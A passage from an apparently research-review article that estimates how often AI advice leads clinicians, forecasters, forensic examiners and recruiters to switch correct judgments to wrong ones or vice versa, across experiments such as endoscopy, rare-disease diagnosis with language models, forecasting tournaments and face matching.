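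- In the largest, 274 specialists and trainees watched short endoscopy videos and looked for bleeding or inflamed areas, or scored the severity of ulcerative colitis. The AI marked suspicious areas with arrows and circles.
- Seven orthopedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays with the help of a trained model and its heatmaps.
- At a hospital in Siena, 21 medical professionals interpreted ECGs. They saw a diagnosis and then a written explanation. A cardiologist had written the explanations and made 40 percent of them wrong or not quite relevant.
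- Twelve radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans. Half of the scans came with a heatmap.

The advice in all but the X-ray experiment came from a simulated AI with an accuracy the researchers had chosen.

The published indices don't include the two switch rates, but we can estimate them. Let *s* be the share of answers that changed to match the AI's, and *o* the balance of those changes, from −1 if all were harmful to +1 if all were beneficial. Then:

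- Beneficial switches, as a share of all cases = *s*(1 + *o*)/2
- Harmful switches, as a share of all cases = *s*(1 − *o*)/2

For endoscopy, *s* is 0.07 and *o* is 0.44, so beneficial switches made up 5.0 percent of cases and harmful ones 2.0 percent. The published automation bias ratio of 0.21 implies that clinicians resisted wrong advice in about 8.7 percent of cases. Adding the harmful switches to these gives harm opportunities in about 10.7 percent of cases, and a harmful switch rate of 18 percent. The beneficial switch rate can be calculated in the same way from the self-anchoring ratio.

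| Task | Clinicians | Cases | AI accuracy | Harm opportunities | Harmful switch rate | Beneficial switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 274 | Up to 90 | 80% | About 1,300 | 18% | 35% |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 12 | 78% | About 16 | 18% | 81% |
| ECGs | 21 | 20 | 70% | About 26 | 24% | 51% |
| Knee MRI | 12 | 120 | 80% | About 175 | 2% | 14% |

These are estimates from rounded figures, and they assume only two possible answers, which isn't true of the colitis scores. The ECG row is the least reliable. Working alone, participants were right 56 percent of the time, and the published odds of error imply that they reached about 67 percent with the AI. But they changed only 10 percent of their answers, too few to produce an 11-point gain. The spine row is based on only about three harmful switches.

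The endoscopy and knee results are firmer, but they differ. The knee radiologists almost never gave way to wrong advice, but they also ignored the AI in about six out of seven cases where it could have corrected them. Alone, they were about as accurate as the AI (79 percent against 80), so they had no strong reason to defer to it, and their accuracy rose by only about one point. The endoscopists followed wrong advice far more readily, yet their accuracy rose by about three points.

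The knee experiment also shows that blaming the AI for every lost diagnosis can be misleading. The radiologists changed 6 percent of their answers. Half of those changes brought them into line with the AI, and the other half moved them away from an answer that matched the AI's. They changed a correct answer to a wrong one in about 2.5 percent of cases, but in roughly nine out of ten of those cases their original answer had matched the AI's. A second look at a borderline scan is a more likely cause of these errors than the AI's advice.

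### Diagnosis with language models

A language model can suggest diagnoses from a written description, so the doctor doesn't have to enter findings one by one as in QMR. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, tested this with 42 Chinese orthopedic physicians, 27 of intermediate rank and 15 senior. They all diagnosed the same 40 short cases, each describing a different rare disease. Later the same day they diagnosed the cases again after seeing a main diagnosis and five alternatives from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a warning that these might be wrong.

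This is the most favorable result in this section. In 1,680 pairs of diagnoses, the physicians went from wrong to right 435 times (25.9 percent) and never from right to wrong. They were right both times in 808 pairs and wrong both times in 437. Every physician improved, by 17.5 to 35 percentage points.

But the physicians had few chances to be misled. Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in only four of the 40 cases, which gives 168 pairs with wrong advice. In each of those four cases, no more than half of the physicians in either group were initially right, which means at most 13 intermediate and seven senior physicians. That gives at most 80 harm opportunities in total, and there may have been far fewer. If there were only five, even physicians who adopted the wrong advice a third of the time would have had about a one-in-eight chance of making no harmful switches.

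Even 80 opportunities would be weaker evidence than they seem, because they would all come from the same four suggestions. If none of these was convincing, even a credulous group would have made no harmful switches. In at least one of the four cases, asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, Claude also listed the correct disease among its alternatives, so the advice wasn't entirely wrong. Most senior physicians missed this case on the first attempt but got it right on the second.

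Li and colleagues could easily have tested the physicians' resistance to wrong advice more severely. They tried four models before choosing one, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V3.2, was wrong in 13 of the 40 cases. Using its suggestions would have produced 546 pairs with wrong advice, though choosing an accurate model was better for patients.

None of the orthopedic physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis that Claude supported, whereas clinicians in the melanoma study did so in 7 percent of such cases. The melanoma clinicians waited at least two weeks between readings, while the orthopedic physicians probably remembered their answers from a few hours earlier and kept them when the model agreed. A same-day experiment has the advantage of less random switching, but the absence of such losses may partly be due to physicians remembering their first answers.

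The 435 corrections probably overstate the benefit, for two reasons. The physicians had no books or internet access in the first round, although physicians normally look things up when diagnosing a rare disease. In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, 26 clinicians could use textbooks, articles and web searches before turning to the software. The software still reduced the share of cases in which they missed the diagnosis from 28 to 15 percent, but the gain was only half as large as in the orthopedic study. The scoring behind the 435 corrections was also strict. A physician who wrote "dystonia" when the answer was "primary hereditary dystonia" was marked wrong, so copying the model's more exact term could turn a nearly correct answer into a correct one.

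In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real admission records that had never been public. They recruited 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels from doctors just out of residency to consultant hematologists. Each physician diagnosed five cases three times: alone, after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and after reading the model's reasoning. Scores rose significantly after physicians saw the suggestions, but did not rise significantly again after they read the reasoning.

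This experiment probably had a higher proportion of wrong advice than the orthopedic one. In an earlier test on 158 records, a preview version of the model included the correct disease among its ten suggestions 70 percent of the time. At that rate, about 42 of the 140 case readings would have come with a list that lacked the correct disease. Of those, only the readings in which the physician was right at first would have been harm opportunities.

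Yu and colleagues report that the odds of a physician's performance staying the same or declining were 46 times as high when the list lacked the right answer. They warn that such lists may mislead clinicians, but the comparison doesn't establish this because it combines unchanged and worse answers. A physician who was right and ignored a bad list counts as unchanged, just like one who was wrong and got no help. Since a list without the correct disease can hardly lead anyone to it, a large ratio was almost inevitable. The 95 percent interval, from 6 to nearly 5,900, suggests that almost nobody in this group improved. Separate counts of harmful switches and successful refusals would have shown whether the lists misled physicians.

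### The losses on a common denominator

The next table compares the clinical experiments on one scale, including four from the first section. The first two percentage columns show shares of all cases. The last column shows the share of correct first judgments that clinicians changed to incorrect ones. The figures include every change of answer, whatever the AI advised, except in the tumor-cell experiment, where only switches to the AI's side of the 25 percent line count.

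| Experiment | Pairs of answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Correct first judgments lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1,508 | 8.1% | 14.5% | 12.2% |
| Spine X-rays | 84 | 7.3% | 16.7% | About 9% |
| Tumor cells | 560 | 6.8% | 5.2% | Unknown |
| ILIAD and QMR | 1,935 | 6.0% | 12.0% | 15.3% |
| Prescriptions | 520 | 5.2% | 13.1% | 10.3% |
| Brain MRI, DeepSeek-R1 | 500 | 4.8% | 20.8% | Unknown |
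| Endoscopy | About 12,000 | 2.5% | 5.5% | About 3% |
| Knee MRI | 1,440 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Children's fractures | 5,016 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| ECGs | 420 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Lung nodules | 140 | 0.7% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Orthopedic rare diseases | 1,680 | 0% | 25.9% | 0% |

Clinicians gained more correct answers than they lost in every experiment except the one on tumor cells, where the difference could easily be due to chance. They typically corrected two or three wrong judgments for every correct one they lost, but only about 1.4 for knee MRI.

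The losses vary much more than the designs would suggest. Part of the variation comes from the AI's error rate, and part from the time between answers. The melanoma and tumor-cell experiments had some of the highest losses, but they left at least two weeks between answers, so some of those losses would probably have happened without the advice. The Leipzig fracture experiment, where advice followed almost immediately, had one of the lowest.

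The clinicians using ILIAD and QMR lost correct answers at four times the rate of the Leipzig residents when counting all cases, but at nine times the rate when counting only cases first judged correctly.

### Expertise, confidence and difficulty

Less experienced clinicians usually gain more from advice, mainly because they have more mistakes to correct. Friedman and colleagues found the largest improvements among students. In the blood disease experiment, doctors without hematology training improved significantly, while specialists did not. The two groups no longer differed significantly after seeing the AI's suggestions.

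This doesn't mean that novices are better at using advice. In the orthopedic experiment, accuracy rose by about the same amount in both groups, 26.6 points for intermediate physicians and 24.7 for senior ones. But the senior physicians had made fewer mistakes and corrected a larger share of them, 148 of 248 (60 percent), compared with 287 of 624 (46 percent) for the intermediate physicians. Knowing more about a disease may help a doctor recognize the right diagnosis on seeing it. The two groups may also have missed different cases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

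There is less evidence that expertise protects against harmful switches. The radiography students lost far more than their qualified colleagues when the AI was wrong, and Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts with more years of experience relied less on the AI. They also cite an experiment by Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis that conflicted with the software's. Goddard found that less experienced general practitioners switched more often but did not make more harmful switches. Her experiment recorded only 27 harmful switches among 26 doctors, so it could have missed a real difference.

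Confidence in a first judgment makes people less likely to change it. Experts who were more sure of their unaided tumor-cell estimates relied less on the AI. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians who were more certain at the start asked for less information and changed their diagnosis less often. This prevents harm only if the confident answers are correct, because a doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis will resist correction just as firmly.

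Advice can also make clinicians more confident. In the same experiments, physicians who saw their favored diagnosis on a list of suggestions tended to become more certain, and they changed their minds less often than physicians whose list left it out. Pathology experts who felt more confident about their assisted estimates had relied more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured this confidence after the advice, so it can't be used to predict harmful switches.

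Campagner and colleagues split the knee radiologists into two halves by average confidence. They recommend showing less confident radiologists the AI's diagnosis without a heatmap. For more confident radiologists, they recommend either adding the heatmap or not using the AI at all, because it did not significantly improve their accuracy. Each half had only about six radiologists, which is too few to base hospital policy on.

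Harder cases make people less sure and so more willing to switch, but they also leave fewer correct first judgments to lose. Goddard found that difficulty did influence how often the general practitioners changed their prescriptions. On very hard cases, such as the four that both Claude and most of the orthopedic physicians got wrong, there may be hardly any harm opportunities. On very easy ones, doctors are right and sure of it. Harmful switches should therefore be most common on cases of moderate difficulty, which doctors usually get right without being certain and the AI sometimes gets wrong. None of these experiments sorted its cases finely enough to test this. The trial of early and late suggestions found no significant difference in benefit between easier and harder cases, but it measured only accuracy, so gains and losses could both have increased with difficulty and offset each other.

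## Forecasting experiments, where advice moves a probability

When a doctor changes a diagnosis from "fracture" to "no fracture", researchers can use the reference standard to determine whether the switch was harmful. Forecasters usually adjust a probability instead of switching answers. For example, someone who puts the chance of an election upset at 80 percent may see an AI's estimate of 20 percent and move to 50. None of these numbers is simply right or wrong, and nobody can score them until after the election.

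Researchers can learn more by measuring how far a person's forecast moved, and whether the move improved their score, than by treating every forecast above 50 percent as a "yes" and counting switches as before. With that count, a fall from 95 to 55 percent would be no change, while a fall from 51 to 49 would be a switch.

### Measuring a revision

The usual measure of distance, the weight of advice, divides how far the person moved by how far the advice was from their first forecast. In the election example, it is (0.5 − 0.8)/(0.2 − 0.8), or 0.5. It is undefined when the advice matches the first forecast. Researchers often set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, as Logg, Minson and Moore did in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). Setting negative values to 0 hides the people who moved away from the advice.

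Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. On average, people moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. The description was the only factor that independently predicted how far people moved, so a flattering description of a poor system could seriously harm their judgments.

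The usual measure of whether a revision helped is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose advice moves a forecast from 0.8 to 0.5. If the event happens, the first forecast scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and the revised one scores 0.25. The revision is harmful because it worsens the score, here by 0.21. If the event doesn't happen, the same revision improves the score from 0.64 to 0.25.

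A single outcome is a poor test of any decision, especially a revised probability. Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, a forecaster first says 80, and a perfect AI advises 60. Adopting the advice makes the forecaster's Brier score worse by 0.12 if the event happens and better by 0.28 if it doesn't. Over many such questions, harmful revisions will outnumber beneficial ones by about three to two, yet the average score will improve by 0.04. Counting harmful revisions would therefore make perfect advice look bad, so the average change in score is a better measure.

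Estimating that average reliably also takes many questions, because the expected gain would reach twice its standard error only with 96 independent questions like this one. Recruiting more people to answer the same question wouldn't help, since they would all share one outcome.

### Experiments that recorded a first forecast

Logg and colleagues asked 301 online workers and 70 US national security professionals to estimate the probability of three events, then showed them advice and let them revise their estimates. Everyone saw the same numbers, which came from people in a forecasting tournament, but some saw them labeled as an algorithm's estimate.

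| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A North American or EU country, or the EU itself, imposes sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 0.77 |
| The United Kingdom formally starts leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.21 |

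(Logg and colleagues use a version of the score that is twice as large.)

The sanctions came on December 29, days before the deadline, so anyone who had started above 12 percent and moved toward the advice made a harmful revision. A move from 40 to 26 percent, for example, worsened the score from 0.36 to 0.55. Tesla fell short by only 3,770 cars. If it had delivered enough cars to close that gap, downward revisions on that question would have been harmful too.

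The online workers gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to either source. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals ended up less accurate than the online workers. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice made the professionals less accurate. That is plausible, but they compared final scores, which don't show how much revising changed each group's accuracy. Three outcomes are also far too few to establish that experts in general should listen more to advice.

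Other experiments on political forecasting also found that people use advice too little. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) describes three earlier studies in which forecasters revised only about half the time, although the advice would have improved their accuracy on average. It made no difference whether the advice came from human experts, an algorithm or a mixture of the two. The unrevised forecasts are the closest counterpart in these studies to missed corrections.

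*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments in which people made a first forecast, then chose whether to request advice and from whom. They tended to choose hybrid human–algorithm advice when it was available, but having that option didn't make them more accurate. When advice cost something, people requested it more selectively and gained more accuracy when they did, perhaps because they saved their requests for the questions they were least sure about. A larger gain per request doesn't guarantee a larger total gain, though, because fewer requests mean fewer chances to benefit.

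*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) is the clearest report of AI advice making forecasts worse. Nearly 300 managers and executives looked at recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and predicted the price a month later. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the others discussed the stock with peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Peer discussion made people more cautious and improved their forecasts.

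The peer group makes it unlikely that people became optimistic just from thinking about Nvidia for longer, so the shift probably reflects how they responded to ChatGPT. But everyone predicted the same price on the same date, so the experiment had only one outcome, and the harm depended on what the market did that month. If the shares had risen far enough, the same revisions would have improved the ChatGPT group's accuracy.

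An AI can also make people less overconfident. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer, practiced with an AI that was 94 percent accurate, and then judged new images without it. In the group that saw the AI's original probabilities, which were cautious for such an accurate system, the part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration (the mismatch between stated probabilities and how often people are right) fell by about a third, from roughly 0.06 to 0.04. It didn't improve for people who saw more confident probabilities that matched the AI's true accuracy, or who saw only its yes-or-no answers. Because the images before and after practice were different, the improvement came from learning rather than from revising earlier estimates, so weight of advice would not measure it.

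### Two AI advisors at once

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played a city manager who made a numerical forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. In rounds with two recommendations, one from an "enterprise AI" and one from a "personal AI", participants gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight and divided the rest between the two recommendations.

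Liu and Sinchaisri also tested whether one advisor could cancel the other's error by erring in the opposite direction. Suppose the true figure is 100, the participant first says 130 and the personal AI says 120. With equal weights on all three numbers, accurate advice of 100 from the enterprise AI would produce a final forecast of about 117. Deliberately wrong advice of 80 would lower it to 110. Adjusting the advice this way reduced the average final error in the experiment but didn't eliminate it. Wrong advice can therefore improve a person's answer, which can't happen in the yes-or-no tasks researchers use to count harmful switches.

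### Estimating influence without a first forecast

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, studied volunteers who forecast political and economic events in a tournament. The tournament had 1,085 users and 398 questions over eight months, according to *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023). Everyone saw charts of past data, such as the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar. A randomly chosen group also saw a statistical model's forecast, extrapolated from those data.

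Nobody in the group that saw the model's forecasts recorded their own first, so Abeliuk and colleagues used the group that didn't see them to estimate what those people would have said. If people give the model a weight of *w*, their average forecast should move that fraction of the way toward the model's, and the variance of their forecasts should shrink to (1 − *w*)² of its former size. Fitting both effects gave an average weight of 0.14. The variance alone, which was 0.073 without the model's forecasts and 0.052 with them, implies a weight of about 0.16.

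These are group averages, so the data can't show how many individuals made harmful revisions. They do provide some evidence on whether people could tell good advice from bad. Skilled forecasters gave the model more weight on questions where it outperformed more of the unaided group. This tendency was much weaker among less skilled forecasters, and in their case it could be due to chance. Less skilled forecasters were also more inclined than skilled ones to give the model extra weight when it supported what the group already believed.

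Abeliuk and colleagues then simulated people trusting the model more. Scores improved on questions where the model beat most unaided forecasters and worsened on the others, and the losses were larger than the gains. The weight of 0.14 that people gave the model's advice was therefore probably sensible, although it is low compared with the 0.3 to 0.5 common in other experiments. Benjamin and colleagues report that the whole system was more accurate than a group working without machine forecasts. However, the system also combined human and machine forecasts statistically, so its advantage doesn't measure the average effect of people's own revisions.

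### A deliberately poor assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 online participants a chatbot to consult while they forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Two of the chatbots ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed one to reason like a "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

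The table shows average errors, scaled so that the questions are comparable. Lower is better.

| | Control | Careful assistant | Poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Median forecast, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Median forecast, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

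The poor assistant reduced individual errors by 28 percent and the careful one by 24 percent, but a question about the Bitcoin network's computing power distorts this comparison. Many participants seem to have confused computing power with the currency's price. The poor assistant's users gave far higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41 percent and the poor one by 29 percent. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, but their reason is convincing.

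Surprisingly, even the poor assistant helped. When the researchers asked it for forecasts directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471 percent and the number of commercial flights by 46 percent. But its users were about as accurate as the control group on migrants and much more accurate on flights. Most people have little idea how many commercial flights operate worldwide in a day, so a figure 46 percent too high may still be better than their own guess. The poor assistant's users did worse than the control group only on the ruble exchange rate.

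Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model may itself have helped people think. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the gain. The experiment also can't show how often the chatbots made someone's forecast worse, because participants didn't record a forecast before consulting them. The control group had a chatbot too, so the experiment doesn't compare AI with no AI.

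### When everyone moves toward the same estimate

Organizations often average many people's forecasts, because individual errors partly cancel out. Advice can improve every individual's expected accuracy and still leave the average no better. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier scores are connected by an exact rule:

- Average individual score = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

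Suppose two people give an event chances of 0.9 and 0.5, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while their average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. Suppose instead that, before the event, an AI had advised 0.7 and both people had moved halfway, to 0.8 and 0.6. The first person's revision would be harmful and the second's beneficial, and the average individual error would fall to 0.10. The average forecast would still be 0.7, with the same error of 0.09.

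By this rule, the fall in variance that Abeliuk and colleagues measured would improve individual scores by 0.021 even if the group's average forecast became no more accurate. An evaluation based only on individual scores would count that improvement as a benefit of the machine, but an organization that uses the average forecast would gain nothing from it.

Advice can also make a group's forecast worse while making its members' own forecasts better. Without the Bitcoin question, people with the poor assistant made smaller errors than the control group, but the error of their median forecast was almost twice the control group's (0.28 against 0.15). The assistant probably prevented some wild guesses while pushing many users in the same wrong direction, and taking the median can't remove an error that most people share. When the Bitcoin question is included, though, the poor assistant's users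 had the best median of the three groups. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that their data show no consistent harm to group forecasts, which is fair because the result depends on one of the six questions.

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) simulates 60 people judging whether online information is true. When each simulated person received a separate AI prediction with independent errors, the group never did worse than it would have without AI, even if people trusted a weak AI too much. The group could do worse when everyone received the same prediction. Real people who use the same language model are unlikely to get independent errors, because the model has the same gaps in its knowledge whoever is asking.

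As a safeguard, an organization can record people's forecasts before they see the AI's advice, then combine those forecasts with the AI's estimate. Research cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that mixed groups of people and language models outperformed groups of either alone.

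## Experiments with wrong advice in forensic matching and hiring

Fingerprint examiners and recruiters both compare candidates, often after software has ranked or screened them. Researchers in both fields study wrong advice by planting errors in the software's output, then comparing people's answers with those of a group without advice or with answers to other cases. They have rarely recorded each person's answer both before and after the advice. None of the forensic or hiring experiments with computer advice described here directly counted harmful switches, although several allow a reasonable estimate.

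Researchers can test fingerprint matching with prints from known fingers, so they know whether two prints match. In hiring, nobody knows which of ten applicants would do a job best, because at most a few of them ever do it.

### Computer-ranked fingerprints

When investigators find a fingerprint at a crime scene, software can search a database and list the most similar prints, closest first. An examiner then compares the crime-scene print with these candidates and decides whether any match. The ranking works as advice because, when a search succeeds, the matching print is usually at the top.

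Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested how misleading rankings affect fingerprint examiners. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework, an average of 160 each, with 15 candidates per list. The researchers moved the matching print up or down the list. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly rejected it (false exclusions) or reached no decision about it (false inconclusives). Examiners were more likely to declare a match with a print from a different finger (a false identification) when that print was near the top. They made false identifications even when the correct print was further down the list.

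This is good evidence that rank causes errors, because the researchers controlled the rank and the examiners were professionals doing their usual work. But no examiner recorded a judgment before seeing the order, so nobody can tell which errors were harmful switches. An examiner who wrongly excludes the 14th candidate may have looked too briefly to ever recognize the match. Taking less care near the bottom of the list is reasonable if matches are rarely there, but a false identification near the top can implicate an innocent person.

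Database searches also make a first judgment harder to obtain, because there is nothing to compare until the computer has found some candidates. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, describe a 2015 experiment by White, Dunn and colleagues with the same difficulty. Software searched a database of millions of faces and picked the eight most similar to a photograph. When the right person was among the eight, participants identified them in 45 percent of trials. When the right person was absent, participants still chose someone in 55 percent. Passport officers who used such software in their daily work also made errors in more than half of their trials.

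### Documenting the analysis first

Forensic laboratories have their own reasons for recording an examiner's early judgments. In 2012, a working group of 34 experts listed 149 potential sources of human error in fingerprint analysis (Newman, 2012, *Experts recommend measures to reduce human error in fingerprint analysis*). One concern is that an examiner who has already seen a suspect's print may start to find its features in a smudged crime-scene mark.

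Many fingerprint examiners follow a procedure called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. A stricter version, linear ACE-V, guards against this kind of influence by fixing the order of the work:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene mark alone, decides whether it is clear enough to use and marks its features, such as points where a ridge ends or splits.
2. The examiner documents this analysis before seeing any reference print.
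3. The examiner compares the mark with the reference print. Any features added or changed at this stage go into the record as later changes.
4. The examiner concludes that the prints match, that they don't, or that the evidence is inconclusive. A second examiner then checks the work.

The same rule can apply to a computer search if the examiner documents the mark before opening the list of candidates. A reviewer can then see which features the examiner found unaided and which they added only after seeing a promising candidate.

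This record contains the examiner's view of one print, but the final answer concerns two, so the record can't serve as the first judgment needed to count harmful switches. If an examiner adds three features after seeing the top-ranked candidate and then wrongly declares a match, the added features suggest that the candidate influenced the analysis. They don't establish that the examiner would otherwise have answered correctly.

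Researchers can use examiners' past casework as their first judgments. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* describes a study in which Dror tested whether examiners would change their minds about prints they had called matches five years earlier. The possible source of bias was information about the case, but the method would also work for computer advice. Because examiners might change their answers over five years anyway, a study like this needs a control group who look at their old cases again without the new information.

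### Matching one face to another

At a passport gate, software compares a traveler's face with one photograph and classifies the two as the same person or different people. This task is easier to study than a database search because a person can judge the pair without help, but researchers have tended to show the computer's answer from the start.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs, with labels that were presented as a computer's decisions and were right half the time. Volunteers could tell matching pairs from nonmatching ones equally well with and without labels. But the labels changed their criterion, meaning how similar two faces had to look before they counted as the same person, and shifted ratings by a full step on the response scale.

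No volunteer rated a pair alone and then again with its label, so the experiment doesn't show how many switches were harmful. A one-step shift changes the answer only if the original rating was close to the line between "same" and "different", which suggests that wrong labels would mostly overturn hesitant judgments. When labels are right half the time, about as many ratings move in the wrong direction as in the right one, but the same shift would raise accuracy if the labels came from a good system.

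Fysh and Bindemann (2018) used somewhat better labels, of which 60 percent were right, 20 percent wrong and 20 percent marked "unresolved". People did best with correct labels. Carragher and Hancock criticize both experiments for not measuring the same participants' unaided performance and for placing the errors on randomly chosen pairs. A real system tends to fail on particular pairs, such as strangers who look alike. Its errors should also be far rarer. The European border agency requires passport gates to accept the wrong person in fewer than 0.1 percent of attempts.

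Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments with 608 UK residents. Each participant judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with a computer's answer shown. Control groups judged both sets without help. The real program behind the simulated system made no mistakes on these faces, so in the first four experiments the researchers planted errors on the pairs that were hardest for it to classify. In the fifth, they chose pairs that people found either very easy or very hard.

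In the table, the effect size is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains.

| System's accuracy | Condition | People alone | People with the system | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Answer only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 0.90 |
| 97.6% | Answer and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 1.46 |
| 92.9% | Participants knew the accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% | 1.00 |
| 92.9% | Participants did not know it | 74.3% | 81.2% | 0.73 |
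| 90.5% | Errors on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% | 0.84 |
| 90.5% | Errors on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% | 0.92 |
| 54.8% | Participants knew the accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% | No clear change |
| 54.8% | Participants did not know it | 76.0% | 75.0% | No clear change |

Participants saw each pair only once, so the answers they gave alone were not first judgments of the pairs they saw with advice. Carragher and Hancock could still compare accuracy on the same pair with and without a wrong label. In the first experiment, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on pairs that showed the same person and by 15 on pairs that showed different people. After adjusting for changes in the control group, the falls were 10 and 12 points. These figures are uncertain because the 53 people who had the system gave only 106 answers to wrongly labeled pairs, all about the same four pairs.

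Rejecting good advice caused far more mistakes than switching to bad advice. With the 97.6 percent accurate system, the average participant in the first experiment made about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs. The system was wrong on only two of those pairs, so each person made at most two harmful switches, and at least 12 of the 14 mistakes went against correct advice.

The experiment with easy errors was a fairer test of human oversight. The system failed on eight of the 84 pairs, and people working alone got such pairs right about 96 percent of the time. Someone who corrected those eight errors and accepted the system's other answers would have scored close to 100 percent. Participants averaged 83 percent, below the system's 90.5 percent. They made about 14 mistakes each, at least six of them by rejecting the system's correct answers. Accuracy on the easy pairs also fell when the system's label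 was wrong, so some people gave up judgments that almost everyone gets right alone.

Carragher and Hancock find it encouraging that the 54.8 percent system didn't reduce accuracy, even when participants had heard only that it was right on "most" trials. But the system could still have caused harmful switches if its corrections offset them. If its errors were unrelated to the participants' own, accuracy would have stayed the same if they accepted correct advice about 2.3 times as often as wrong advice. For example, they could have accepted 47 percent of its corrections and made harmful switches at 20 percent of opportunities. Accuracy would also have stayed the same if they had ignored the system.

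Later studies looked at conditions closer to those at a border. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people rely more on the computer when masks make faces harder to compare. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, reports that the technology helps when mismatches are rare. Mismatches made up half of the pairs in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, but at a real gate they are so rare that an officer might work for years without meeting an impostor whom the software had accepted.

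### Hiring without a known right answer

Researchers have to decide who should have been chosen before they can call a change of mind in hiring harmful. Most invent a job with stated requirements and create some applicants who meet them and some who don't. Others ask people to rate the resumes beforehand. Both methods test whether participants apply a set of criteria, which is only part of what recruiters do. A recruiter who prefers an applicant without the required degree may be making a mistake or may have noticed something more important.

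An experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), reported in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, illustrates the difficulty. They asked 694 French professionals involved in recruitment to compare two resumes for a human resources manager. One fitted the job description exactly and the other was meant to be clearly weaker, and four specialists had reviewed the materials. Without advice, 35.8 percent of participants ranked the weaker resume first. They may have read carelessly, or the "correct" answer may have been less obvious than the researchers intended.

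Other participants saw a recommendation for either the stronger or the weaker resume, attributed to either an algorithm or the head of a recruitment agency. When the algorithm recommended the weaker resume, 55.4 percent ranked it first, compared with 40 percent when the agency head recommended it. Yet participants reported more trust in the human expert. More experienced recruiters were somewhat more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong recommendation.

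Participants did not rank the resumes before seeing the advice, so the experiment can only give a range for the harmful switch rate. Correct rankings fell from 64.2 percent without advice to 44.6 percent with wrong algorithmic advice. The harmful switch rate was 31 percent if no one switched from the wrong ranking to the correct one after seeing the wrong advice, but it could have been as high as 86 percent if some people did. These estimates cover only one pair of resumes.

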